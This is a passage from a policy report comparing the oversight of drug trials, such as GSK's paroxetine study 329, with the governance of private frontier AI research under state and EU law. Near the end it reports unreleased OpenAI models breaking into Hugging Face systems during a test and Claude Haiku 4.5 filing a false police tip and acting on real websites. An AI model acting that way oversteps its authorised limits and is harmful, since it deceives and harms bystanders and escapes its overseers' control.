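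This mattered most for uses that the FDA had not approved. Once a drug is approved for one condition or age group, doctors may prescribe it "off-label" for others. The company does not need to seek approval for those uses, so the FDA may never judge the evidence for them.

### Paroxetine and study 329

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant paroxetine in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had approved it only for adults, but doctors wrote about 2.1 million prescriptions for children and teenagers in 2002, according to the New York Attorney General's *Complaint*, the document that began the state's lawsuit. GSK had tested the drug on young people with depression in three trials that compared it with a placebo, or dummy pill. The complaint describes their results:

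| Trial | Did paroxetine work better than placebo? | "Emotional lability", paroxetine against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 329 | Not on either main measure, but on three of five secondary ones | 6.5% against 1.1% |
| 377 | Not on any measure | 4.4% against 3.2% |
| 701 | No, and placebo did better on the main measure | 3.6% against 1.4%, among those who stayed for the last stage |

GSK used the label "emotional lability" for a group of side effects that included suicidal thoughts and acts as well as crying and mood swings. In study 329, six young people on paroxetine had side effects under this label, too few for firm conclusions. Across the three trials, certain possibly suicidal behaviours were about twice as common on the drug. Doctors needed the results of all three to see this pattern, but only study 329 was published in a journal.

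An internal company memo from 1998 recommended publishing study 329 and said the aim was to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and so limit commercial harm. The paper, published in 2001, concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for teenagers. A product manager sent it to the sales force with a note praising the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". GSK replied that the memo did not reflect its position, according to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*.

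A psychiatrist at Brown University led study 329, and most of the paper's authors were academics. The paper still gave a misleading account of the trial, so the shift to commercial contractors does not explain this case.

GSK gave the FDA the full reports in 2002, when it applied to sell paroxetine for obsessive-compulsive disorder in children. The company had completed the reports on two of the trials four years earlier. In June 2003 British regulators advised doctors not to give the drug to depressed patients under 18, and the FDA issued similar advice that month. The FDA's reviewers had received the evidence only because GSK needed the agency's approval to sell the drug for another use.

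### New York's lawsuit

New York sued GSK in June 2004 for "repeated and persistent fraud" under a state law that covers businesses generally. The state argued that doctors cannot exercise independent judgment if a company shows them only its favourable results. Its evidence included the leaked 1998 memo.

The company settled in less than three months. A spokeswoman said it did so out of a sense of civic responsibility. The company paid $2.5 million and agreed to keep a public online register of its trials for ten years (Kondro, *New standard of disclosure set*, 2004). The register had to include side effects, changes made during a trial and trials stopped early. The order also covered older studies likely to matter to a doctor's judgment (Pink Sheet, *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*, 2004).

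In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used the register to find unpublished trials of GSK's diabetes drug Avandia. They combined these with published trials and reported that the drug raised the risk of heart attack. A later trial did not confirm the increase, and the FDA eased its restrictions on the drug in 2013. Still, the register had let outsiders raise a serious question about a widely used drug.

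British prosecutors investigated whether GSK had delayed telling regulators about paroxetine's risks, but ended the case in 2008 because the laws at the time were too weak, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*.

In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty in the United States to selling paroxetine with false and misleading labelling about its use in patients under 18. The plea was part of a $3 billion settlement that covered several drugs. The Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* also alleges that the company helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about study 329, but the plea did not cover that allegation.

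### Registration before publication

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which included the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. For trials that began after July 1, 2005, researchers had to enter the plan in a public register before enrolling the first patient. They also had to name the main result they would measure.

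A public register makes it harder to hide a trial, because outsiders can see that it began and ask what happened. It also makes it harder to change the main measure after seeing the results. In study 329, GSK's team added a measure to its analysis, and paroxetine did better than placebo on that measure.

In response, the number of studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, according to a count by the officials who ran it. The editors had no legal power over drug companies. But companies relied on articles in respected journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs, and the editors would no longer publish unregistered trials.

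Journals have been much less effective at correcting what they have already published. In 2015 researchers reanalysed study 329, using detailed reports that GSK had put online because of the New York settlement, and found paroxetine "ineffective and unsafe" for teenagers. The journal attached a warning to the original paper only in 2025, after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, ruling that the article was not a consumer product under the local law, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). In April the journal was still investigating.

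### The 2007 law and the 2017 rule

The editors' policy covered only registration, so a company could still register a trial and never release the results. In 2007 Congress required the sponsor, the organization in charge of a trial, to both register the trial and report its results for many trials of drugs and medical devices. The sponsor must normally post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, even if someone else pays for the trial.

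The law was so unclear that people disagreed about which trials it covered. A government rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of these questions. The duty to report now applies "regardless of whether the product ultimately receives marketing approval", as Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains, though a sponsor can postpone reporting while it seeks approval. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late.

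The first results required under the new rule were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked the register as it stood in September 2019 for their 2020 paper, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. By then, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted them on time for 40.9 percent of these trials, and either on time or late for 63.8 percent.

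DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting a trial on time were about three times those of sponsors outside industry and the federal government, after adjusting for differences such as sponsor size and trial type. Federal agencies did worst, reporting only 31.4 percent of their trials on time. Experience seems to have mattered a great deal, since sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few. A large drug company has staff who handle this paperwork, while a university may leave it to a busy researcher.

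Once a trial was overdue, though, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. This may be because universities were often just slow, while some companies had decided not to report, but the study did not test this explanation.

### Enforcement since 2020

More trials now appear to have results, though a large share still do not. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 percent of the studies that were very likely covered and past their deadline. The comparable figure in the 2019 data was about 36 percent, but the two analyses may have counted trials differently, so the improvement is uncertain. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded.

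A reminder carries no penalty. The FDA then sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem, followed by a formal notice of noncompliance and then a possible fine. By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the most recent went to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

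Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, said in an undated briefing that the FDA had never fined anyone for failing to report trial results, although sponsors usually complied once they received a formal notice. The group asked the agency to impose fines and publish its pre-notices. The FDA agreed to publish them but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. If formal notices work as well as the campaigners say, the FDA could probably get many more results reported just by sending more notices.

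### Why companies gave way

The FDA could demand evidence because it controlled sales, but that power is weaker once a drug is on the market. The agency approves some products on condition that the company does further studies. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) shows from FDA records that many of these studies are late. *Study* (RAPS, 2026), a research summary from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined. Both findings may be right, because a company can finish a study years late, while patients go on taking the drug.

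Journals had power over companies because companies wanted the prestige of publication, and that power extended to trials that would never support an application to the FDA. Courts could impose duties that neither the journals nor the FDA had imposed, such as GSK's duty to keep a register. They could also make companies hand over documents. The 1998 memo was leaked, but lawsuits by patients' families later brought out internal papers about how the article on study 329 was written. All of this depended on someone suspecting that something had been hidden.

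### Research without a product

Drug approval does little to control research that never leads to an application for approval. In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, on men who had had heart attacks. Nine of the men taking it died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers thought the difference was due to chance. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the researchers did not publish the trial until 1993. By then, doctors had given similar drugs to many patients, and a large American trial had shown that two of those drugs increased deaths.

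The 2017 rule would require a company to report the results of a similar trial that fell under US law, even if the company had abandoned the drug. The rule does not cover phase 1 trials, in which people take a drug for the first time. A company needs the FDA's permission to run those trials, but it does not have to publish the results.

Before human testing begins, a company may have no duties to the FDA. It can study a compound in cells and animals for years, then drop it without telling the agency what it found, though other rules may cover the animals or laboratory safety. A company that never plans to sell a drug or device may have no dealings with the FDA, which is why the agency had no authority over Facebook's experiment on its users' moods.

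## How frontier AI research came to sit in private firms

Governments paid for much of the early work in AI and still support a great deal of it, but in the 2010s the most ambitious projects began to cost more than grants could cover. Companies that expected to make money from the results took over. No funding ban caused this shift. The largest models now come from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

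A model is a program that a computer produces by adjusting up to trillions of numbers until the program does well on a set of examples. Developers call this process "training" and the computing power it needs "compute".

### From grants to company budgets

In the 1950s the US Navy funded the perceptron, an early machine that learned from examples. In the 1960s the Defense Department paid for AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford. Canadian public money later helped Geoffrey Hinton keep working on neural networks, the method behind today's models, when few others thought it promising. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained a network that recognized objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. The training took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

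Google bought the trio's start-up the next year. Costs then rose so fast that donations could not cover them either. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, but in 2019 it added a for-profit arm because it expected to need billions more for compute and staff.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured AI research's shift to industry in a 2023 *Science* paper. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. US agencies outside the Defense Department set aside $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021, about as much as Alphabet spent on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2019.

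Hardware and research staff account for most of the cost of developing leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated hardware at 47 to 67 percent of the total and research staff at 29 to 49 percent, with energy making up the rest. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the record cost of a training run rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026. Data has become expensive too, and companies can pay for material that was once free to collect. In 2025, for example, Amazon bought the right to train models on *New York Times* articles.

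Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, partnerships between companies and universities produced five, and a university working alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, so the exact share is uncertain, but the imbalance is far too large for their selection to explain.

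The difference in spending is just as large. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government spent about $5.9 billion on AI grants, contracts and similar agreements in 2024, and $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Anthropic alone paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It paid $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic spends some of its money on answering customers' requests, but the federal figures cover all kinds of AI work, and little of that is frontier research.

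Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts this history with that of the internet, which began as a Defense Department project. Federal agencies defined the technical standards and publicly funded universities built the foundations, so the government already understood the internet when companies moved in. Kim argues that governments had no such part in building frontier AI, and so lost both their view of where it was going and their influence over it.

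Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir point out in *Policy 101* that companies built frontier models on decades of publicly funded research. The grants for that research came with conditions, but the conditions did not apply to the companies that later used the ideas or hired the scientists.

### What a grant would have brought

If a university sought a federal grant to train a frontier model, other scientists would judge the plan before any money arrived. At a company, executives and investors decide, mainly on other grounds. Companies publish long reports on their models, but they choose what to include, and few of the reports go through a journal's review. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed that such review is possible. *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model in September 2025 after eight referees had examined it, and the company added details about training data and safety in response to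 their comments.

A university team would have been expected to publish its methods. OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4 in 2023, when it withheld the model's size, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. Other developers have done much the same. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code and made the code fully open for only four. There is good reason for secrecy when a method could help someone do harm, a concern raised in the dispute over publishing bird flu research. The safety reason for withholding how much electricity a company used is less clear.

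Independent researchers would have had a better chance of checking frontier AI research if it had stayed publicly funded. They can test many commercial models by sending them questions over the internet, which outsiders cannot do with a fertility clinic's techniques. But Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that academics cannot rebuild the largest models and experiment on how they were made. A safety researcher can buy a car, take it apart and use ordinary physics to predict how it will behave, but nobody can yet do this with a large neural network. Trade secrecy also keeps outsiders from seeing how developers trained the network.

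Ethics review would have added much less. Training a model on public web pages often involves no human subjects in the legal sense, in which case the Common Rule does not apply. Under the rule, review boards also should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board could therefore have approved a study of how people use a chatbot without asking whether the chatbot might help someone build a weapon.

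Stanford University has tried to fill this gap with its own funding condition. Since 2020, researchers who want certain AI grants from the university must first describe the risks to society and how they will reduce them, and the university releases the money only once a panel is satisfied. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that 58 percent of the researchers they surveyed thought the process had influenced their project's design. Those researchers were judging their own work, but the scheme shows that a funder can ask about wider harms.

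Finally, a grant would have made the project's existence public. NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) both list their awards online, with the amount and a short description. A company can start training a model without telling anyone. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed requiring developers to register their most advanced models with the national government before deploying them. Developers would confidentially report the compute and data they had used, the tests they had done and the risks they knew of. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so an unregistered one would be hard to sell. Developers still would not have to register models they never deployed.

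Grants would therefore have made frontier research much more visible, but the usual conditions would have done little to stop a dangerous project.

### What companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. They check whether each company discloses 100 pieces of information, on topics such as training data, compute, risk tests and how people use the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by five.

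The scores fell partly because the researchers changed many of the questions, demanded more useful answers to some, and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. But companies also became less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. Changes in scoring also can't explain why AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use, which it had disclosed in 2024.

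Companies reveal least about their training data and compute, and about what happens once people start using a model. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points in the category that covers a model's size and design. Most companies publish tests of what their models can do and what risks they pose. But Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often could not repeat these tests, and only some companies let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, and a model trained on the answers may look more capable than it is.

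IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all these questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying, and its models are not at the frontier. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

Some information now goes to governments or business partners instead of the public. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a review of 13 organizations, warns that private disclosure cannot replace public disclosure. An official may be able to act on a confidential report, but nobody else can tell whether the official acted well.

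### Models that stay inside the company

Much less is known about how companies use models internally, including models they have not released. A company might use an unreleased model to write its software or to help design the next model. The transparency index scores companies on their flagship models, so it provides little information about internal use.

Spending gives a rough idea of how much work outsiders do not see. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about 10 percent of that paid for the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, producing training data, and unreleased models. The estimate does not separate these uses, so it does not show how much went to unreleased models.

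Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, where final training took 23 percent of the research compute budget at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. They could make the comparison because both companies sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their finances. Rules meant to protect investors thus gave outsiders information about AI research that companies rarely volunteer. Denain and Wu hoped that listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would reveal more.

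Financial filings still contain nothing about what an unreleased model can do or who is using it. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), former New York City politician Joe Borelli called for mandatory reporting of AI accidents and for federal cyber rules to cover systems that companies use only internally.

### Is embryo research a good comparison?

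In both embryo research and AI, private money paid for work that few outsiders could check. This similarity doesn't mean that the same remedies will work in both.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that none is a perfect match and that the best model depends on what AI becomes. If dangerous AI needs scarce and expensive equipment, international controls like those on nuclear material might work. If dangerous AI is easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be the better guide. Low-risk AI could be governed as loosely as the internet. Looking at particular features of a technology, as Vermeer does, is also a good way to test the embryo comparison.

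The comparison with fertility medicine works best for expertise. American fertility doctors wrote most of the standards for their own treatments, and AI companies likewise have much of the evidence that a regulator would need. According to Stanford HAI, industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13 percent in 2017–18 to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent and universities' share from 26 to 15 percent. AI developers also do not fully understand how their own models work, so a regulator could not get a complete explanation even by requiring one.

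In both fertility medicine and AI, practice has changed faster than the rules. Fertility clinics quickly adopted sperm injection, before anyone knew which couples it helped. AI products have spread even faster, reaching about 1.2 billion users in three years, according to a Microsoft estimate cited by Wan and colleagues. European lawmakers had designed their AI law around particular uses, such as medical devices, and had to revise it at the last minute after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

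The two shifts had different causes. Moral opposition stopped federal money for embryo research, while frontier AI became too expensive for grants. Congress could reopen embryo funding by leaving a short clause out of a spending law, and NIH could afford the research. Reopening frontier AI to universities would take tens of billions of dollars. But lawmakers can regulate AI companies without first agreeing about when life begins. The political obstacle is more likely to be fear of falling behind. beSpacific's *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which reposts a paper's summary, describes a common argument that restraining the leading companies would hand victory to China. The paper rejects that argument.

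Frontier AI is also far more concentrated than American fertility medicine. A regulator would have to keep track of about 500 fertility clinics, but could visit every leading AI developer in a few weeks. This concentration also gives each company more money and influence to resist regulation, and it may not last. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so other organizations may have the hardware to follow them.

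Fertility research and AI research differ most in who can get hurt. Fertility research mainly puts patients, donors and the resulting children at risk, apart from the disputed question of harm to the embryo. An AI model can harm people who have never used it, for example by helping a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. In July 2026, during a security test, two unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Informed consent cannot protect bystanders, so research on dangerous pathogens is a closer comparison on this point. Borelli also makes that comparison, but the research he objects to had government funding, so his example is a warning about weak supervision more than about private money.

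Software is also easier to copy than anything in a fertility clinic. British inspectors can visit a laboratory and check its embryos against its records. Someone who steals a model's files can make any number of copies, and no regulator can recall them. Vermeer found that effective controls on technology have mostly focused on physical things, and he advised caution about imitating the rules for encryption, which is also software.

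AI depends on chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, so a government could monitor their supply much as it can monitor that of synthetic DNA. This would work better for overseeing the training of new models, which takes thousands of chips, than the running of a stolen one, which takes far fewer.

Embryo research thus helps explain how a field can come to supervise itself, but it offers little guidance on how to change that. Kim prefers the example of genetically modified crops. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food system and who had to prove they were safe, without running rival research programmes. She suggests similar conditions for AI in public services and critical infrastructure, along with standards for disclosing how developers train and test frontier models. The disclosure standards are essential to this plan because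 American rules for genetically engineered products left much of companies' early laboratory work to voluntary compliance, and an AI model can cause harm while it is still in the laboratory.

### Bringing public money back

If research left the public system because of cost, the government could try to bring some of it back by funding it. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and models that their institutions could not afford. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it permanently (Bruch, 2026).

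The Department of Energy has a larger programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order. It is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one system for AI-assisted research. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.97 billion for all its AI work, more than twice the 2026 amount. According to the White House budget, $1.2 billion of the new money would support seven AI supercomputers at two laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. At the same time, the department wants to cut $1.1 billion from its Office of Science, which funds much of the country's basic physics.

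| Spender | What the money is for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Running NAIRR | $35 million over five years | Bruch |
| Energy Department | Genesis Mission awards, and a further call for proposals | $320 million, and $294 million | Institute for Progress |
| Energy Department | All AI work, 2027 request | $1.97 billion | Department of Energy |
| US government | AI grants, contracts and similar agreements, 2024 | $5.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
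| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure, July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI |
| Largest cloud companies | Buildings and equipment, 2026 projection | $770 billion | Epoch AI |

These amounts cover different things, and the NAIRR award excludes the computing that partners provide. Even so, the Energy Department's whole request for a year equals less than three weeks of Anthropic's recent spending.

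Public programmes on this scale can help people check the frontier developers, but they will not produce a rival to them. A university team with enough compute can test a company's safety claims, or study smaller models whose workings are open to inspection. Researchers can learn a great deal from these models even if they are somewhat behind the frontier. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its models' training data and code, and NSF has committed $75 million to its work. Stanford HAI reports that one of the Allen Institute's 2025 models matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with about a ninetieth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. "Matched" overstates the result, since the report's own chart of a mathematics competition shows the Allen Institute's model family at 78 percent and Grok 4 at 93.

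However, NAIRR depends awkwardly on the industry. GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners, so a scientist who wants to test OpenAI's claims may be using resources that OpenAI helped provide. This dependence also reverses the usual relationship behind a funding condition. NIH could set rules for stem cell laboratories because they wanted its money, but the leading AI companies do not need NSF's research grants.

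Some proposals go much further. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded centre at the Commerce Department that could compete with companies for staff. It would mainly give the government expertise. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. Congress would supervise their research, which would be run like a national laboratory's, and their computing would be run like a public utility.

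The expense alone does not rule out public funding of frontier AI research. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, a fifth of the $200 billion that the article says Congress spends on research and development. Congress has paid for projects of that size before, but it would probably have to cut other science or find new money every year.

Critics doubt that the government could develop frontier AI well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI*, a reply to the journalist Ezra Klein's idea of a "public option" model, argues that government cannot keep pace with leading technology companies. This worry is fair when it comes to salaries and speed, but less so for hardware, since Oak Ridge built the world's first recognized exascale supercomputer in 2022. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that public ownership could enable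 state control, and that forcing companies to hand over half their shares, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would probably violate the Constitution. Public funders already make political choices about research. In 2025 NSF cancelled many grants that officials considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting AI-generated fakes.

A public laboratory could also be as secretive as a private one. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the US atomic bomb programme and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it, almost always without their consent. Few Americans knew about it until a newspaper identified some of the patients in 1993. The Energy Department, which inherited the programme's laboratories, still designs nuclear weapons, and its AI budget request for 2027 includes $162 million for weapons activities. Members of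 Congress can examine classified work behind closed doors, but independent scientists cannot check it and the public cannot read the results.

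## Which rules now reach private AI research

No American law requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier AI model, the way a drug company must before it tests a drug on people. Several rules do apply to AI companies, whoever pays for the research. What triggers a rule largely determines whether it covers work inside the company or only the finished product.

| Trigger | Main rules | Do they reach research and internal use? |
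|---|---|---|
| Training a very large model | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes, through safety plans and confidential summaries of risk |
| Releasing a model | State transparency reports, most EU duties, the federal order of June 2026 | Mostly not |
| A serious incident | Reports to state offices and the EU | Yes, if the incident is grave enough |
| A date in the calendar | Illinois audits, yearly from 2028 | Yes, as far as the company's safety plan covers them |
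| Access by foreigners | Federal export controls | Possibly |
| A request from officials | The reported request to pause cryptography research | Yes, but no published rule stands behind it |

### California's safety plans

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

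A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

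Much of this applies before a model is released. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model. Its framework must explain how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it handles the risk that such a model will evade the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of this size to the federal government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

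The public sees much less than the state does. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish. From January 2027 the state must produce an annual report that combines the details of incidents so that nobody can identify the companies.

SB 53 also lets each company write the standard it has to meet. The state can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the framework binds the company more firmly than Geron's ethics board bound Geron. But a company can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a release.

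### New York's register and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a tougher version, which prohibited releasing models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that this version carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December 2025, then signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

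The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's definitions and duties. The amendments cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on dangerous releases. New York is stricter than California on incident reporting, giving companies 72 hours instead of 15 days. Companies need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

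New York also added a register of large developers. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and people officials can contact. Like a licensing requirement, this duty applies before any release, but the statement contains nothing about the model, and the law does not let officials reject a filing on the grounds that the research is dangerous. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

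RAISE exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities, so its duties fall on companies. This reverses the usual pattern in the biomedical cases, where universities had to follow federal conditions that companies could ignore. The exemption matters little in practice, because few universities could afford to train a model large enough for RAISE to cover.

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. It follows the same pattern, including New York's 72 hours and lower penalties, but it also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend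 on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may require the auditor to do so on its premises and without taking notes. The company must publish the audit report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

For the first time, an outside auditor would have a legal right to check a frontier developer's account of itself. The auditor must assess whether the company has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has published an adequate plan and followed it, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may want the contract again next year. Commercial review boards for drug trials have the same conflict of interest.

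Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all three states. But in December 2025 Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and on cutting federal broadband funding to states. The second method is a funding condition used to discourage states from regulating private companies. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block expected California's laws to be among the targets.

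### Europe's exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. All such companies must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

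Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and can restrict or withdraw a model from the market. These powers are much stronger than those of the American states, but most of them apply only to models on the market.

The EU AI Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Neither exemption depends on who funds the work, so a company's unreleased model gets the same treatment as a university's.

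Internal use is harder to classify. Under the Act's introductory text, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. A model that sorts the company's files would probably be exempt. A company would have a weaker case for exempting an unreleased model that writes the software behind its paid chatbot.

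The EU AI Act has one requirement that can apply before a model is released. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so they may have to do this before training ends. Most of the leading Western developers have also signed a code of practice, published in 2025, that commits them to assessing risks during development. The code is voluntary, but following it is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act.

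### Would a false police tip count as an incident?

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the cases minimal. Philadelphia police told reporters that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident was "unacceptable".

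Only the California and EU laws were in force in July. Suppose all the laws had been, and Anthropic had asked its lawyers whether it had to report the tip.

The state laws require reports only about frontier models, and Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's main model lines, may not qualify. Anthropic has not published how much computing went into training it. If the total was below 10^26 operations, California and Illinois would only encourage a report.

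If Haiku did qualify, the event would still have to be a "critical safety incident". California, New York and Illinois define this in almost identical words, with four possibilities:

- **Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's files, and a person dies or is injured.** Nobody stole or altered the model.
- **A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.** A tip that went to spam is nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
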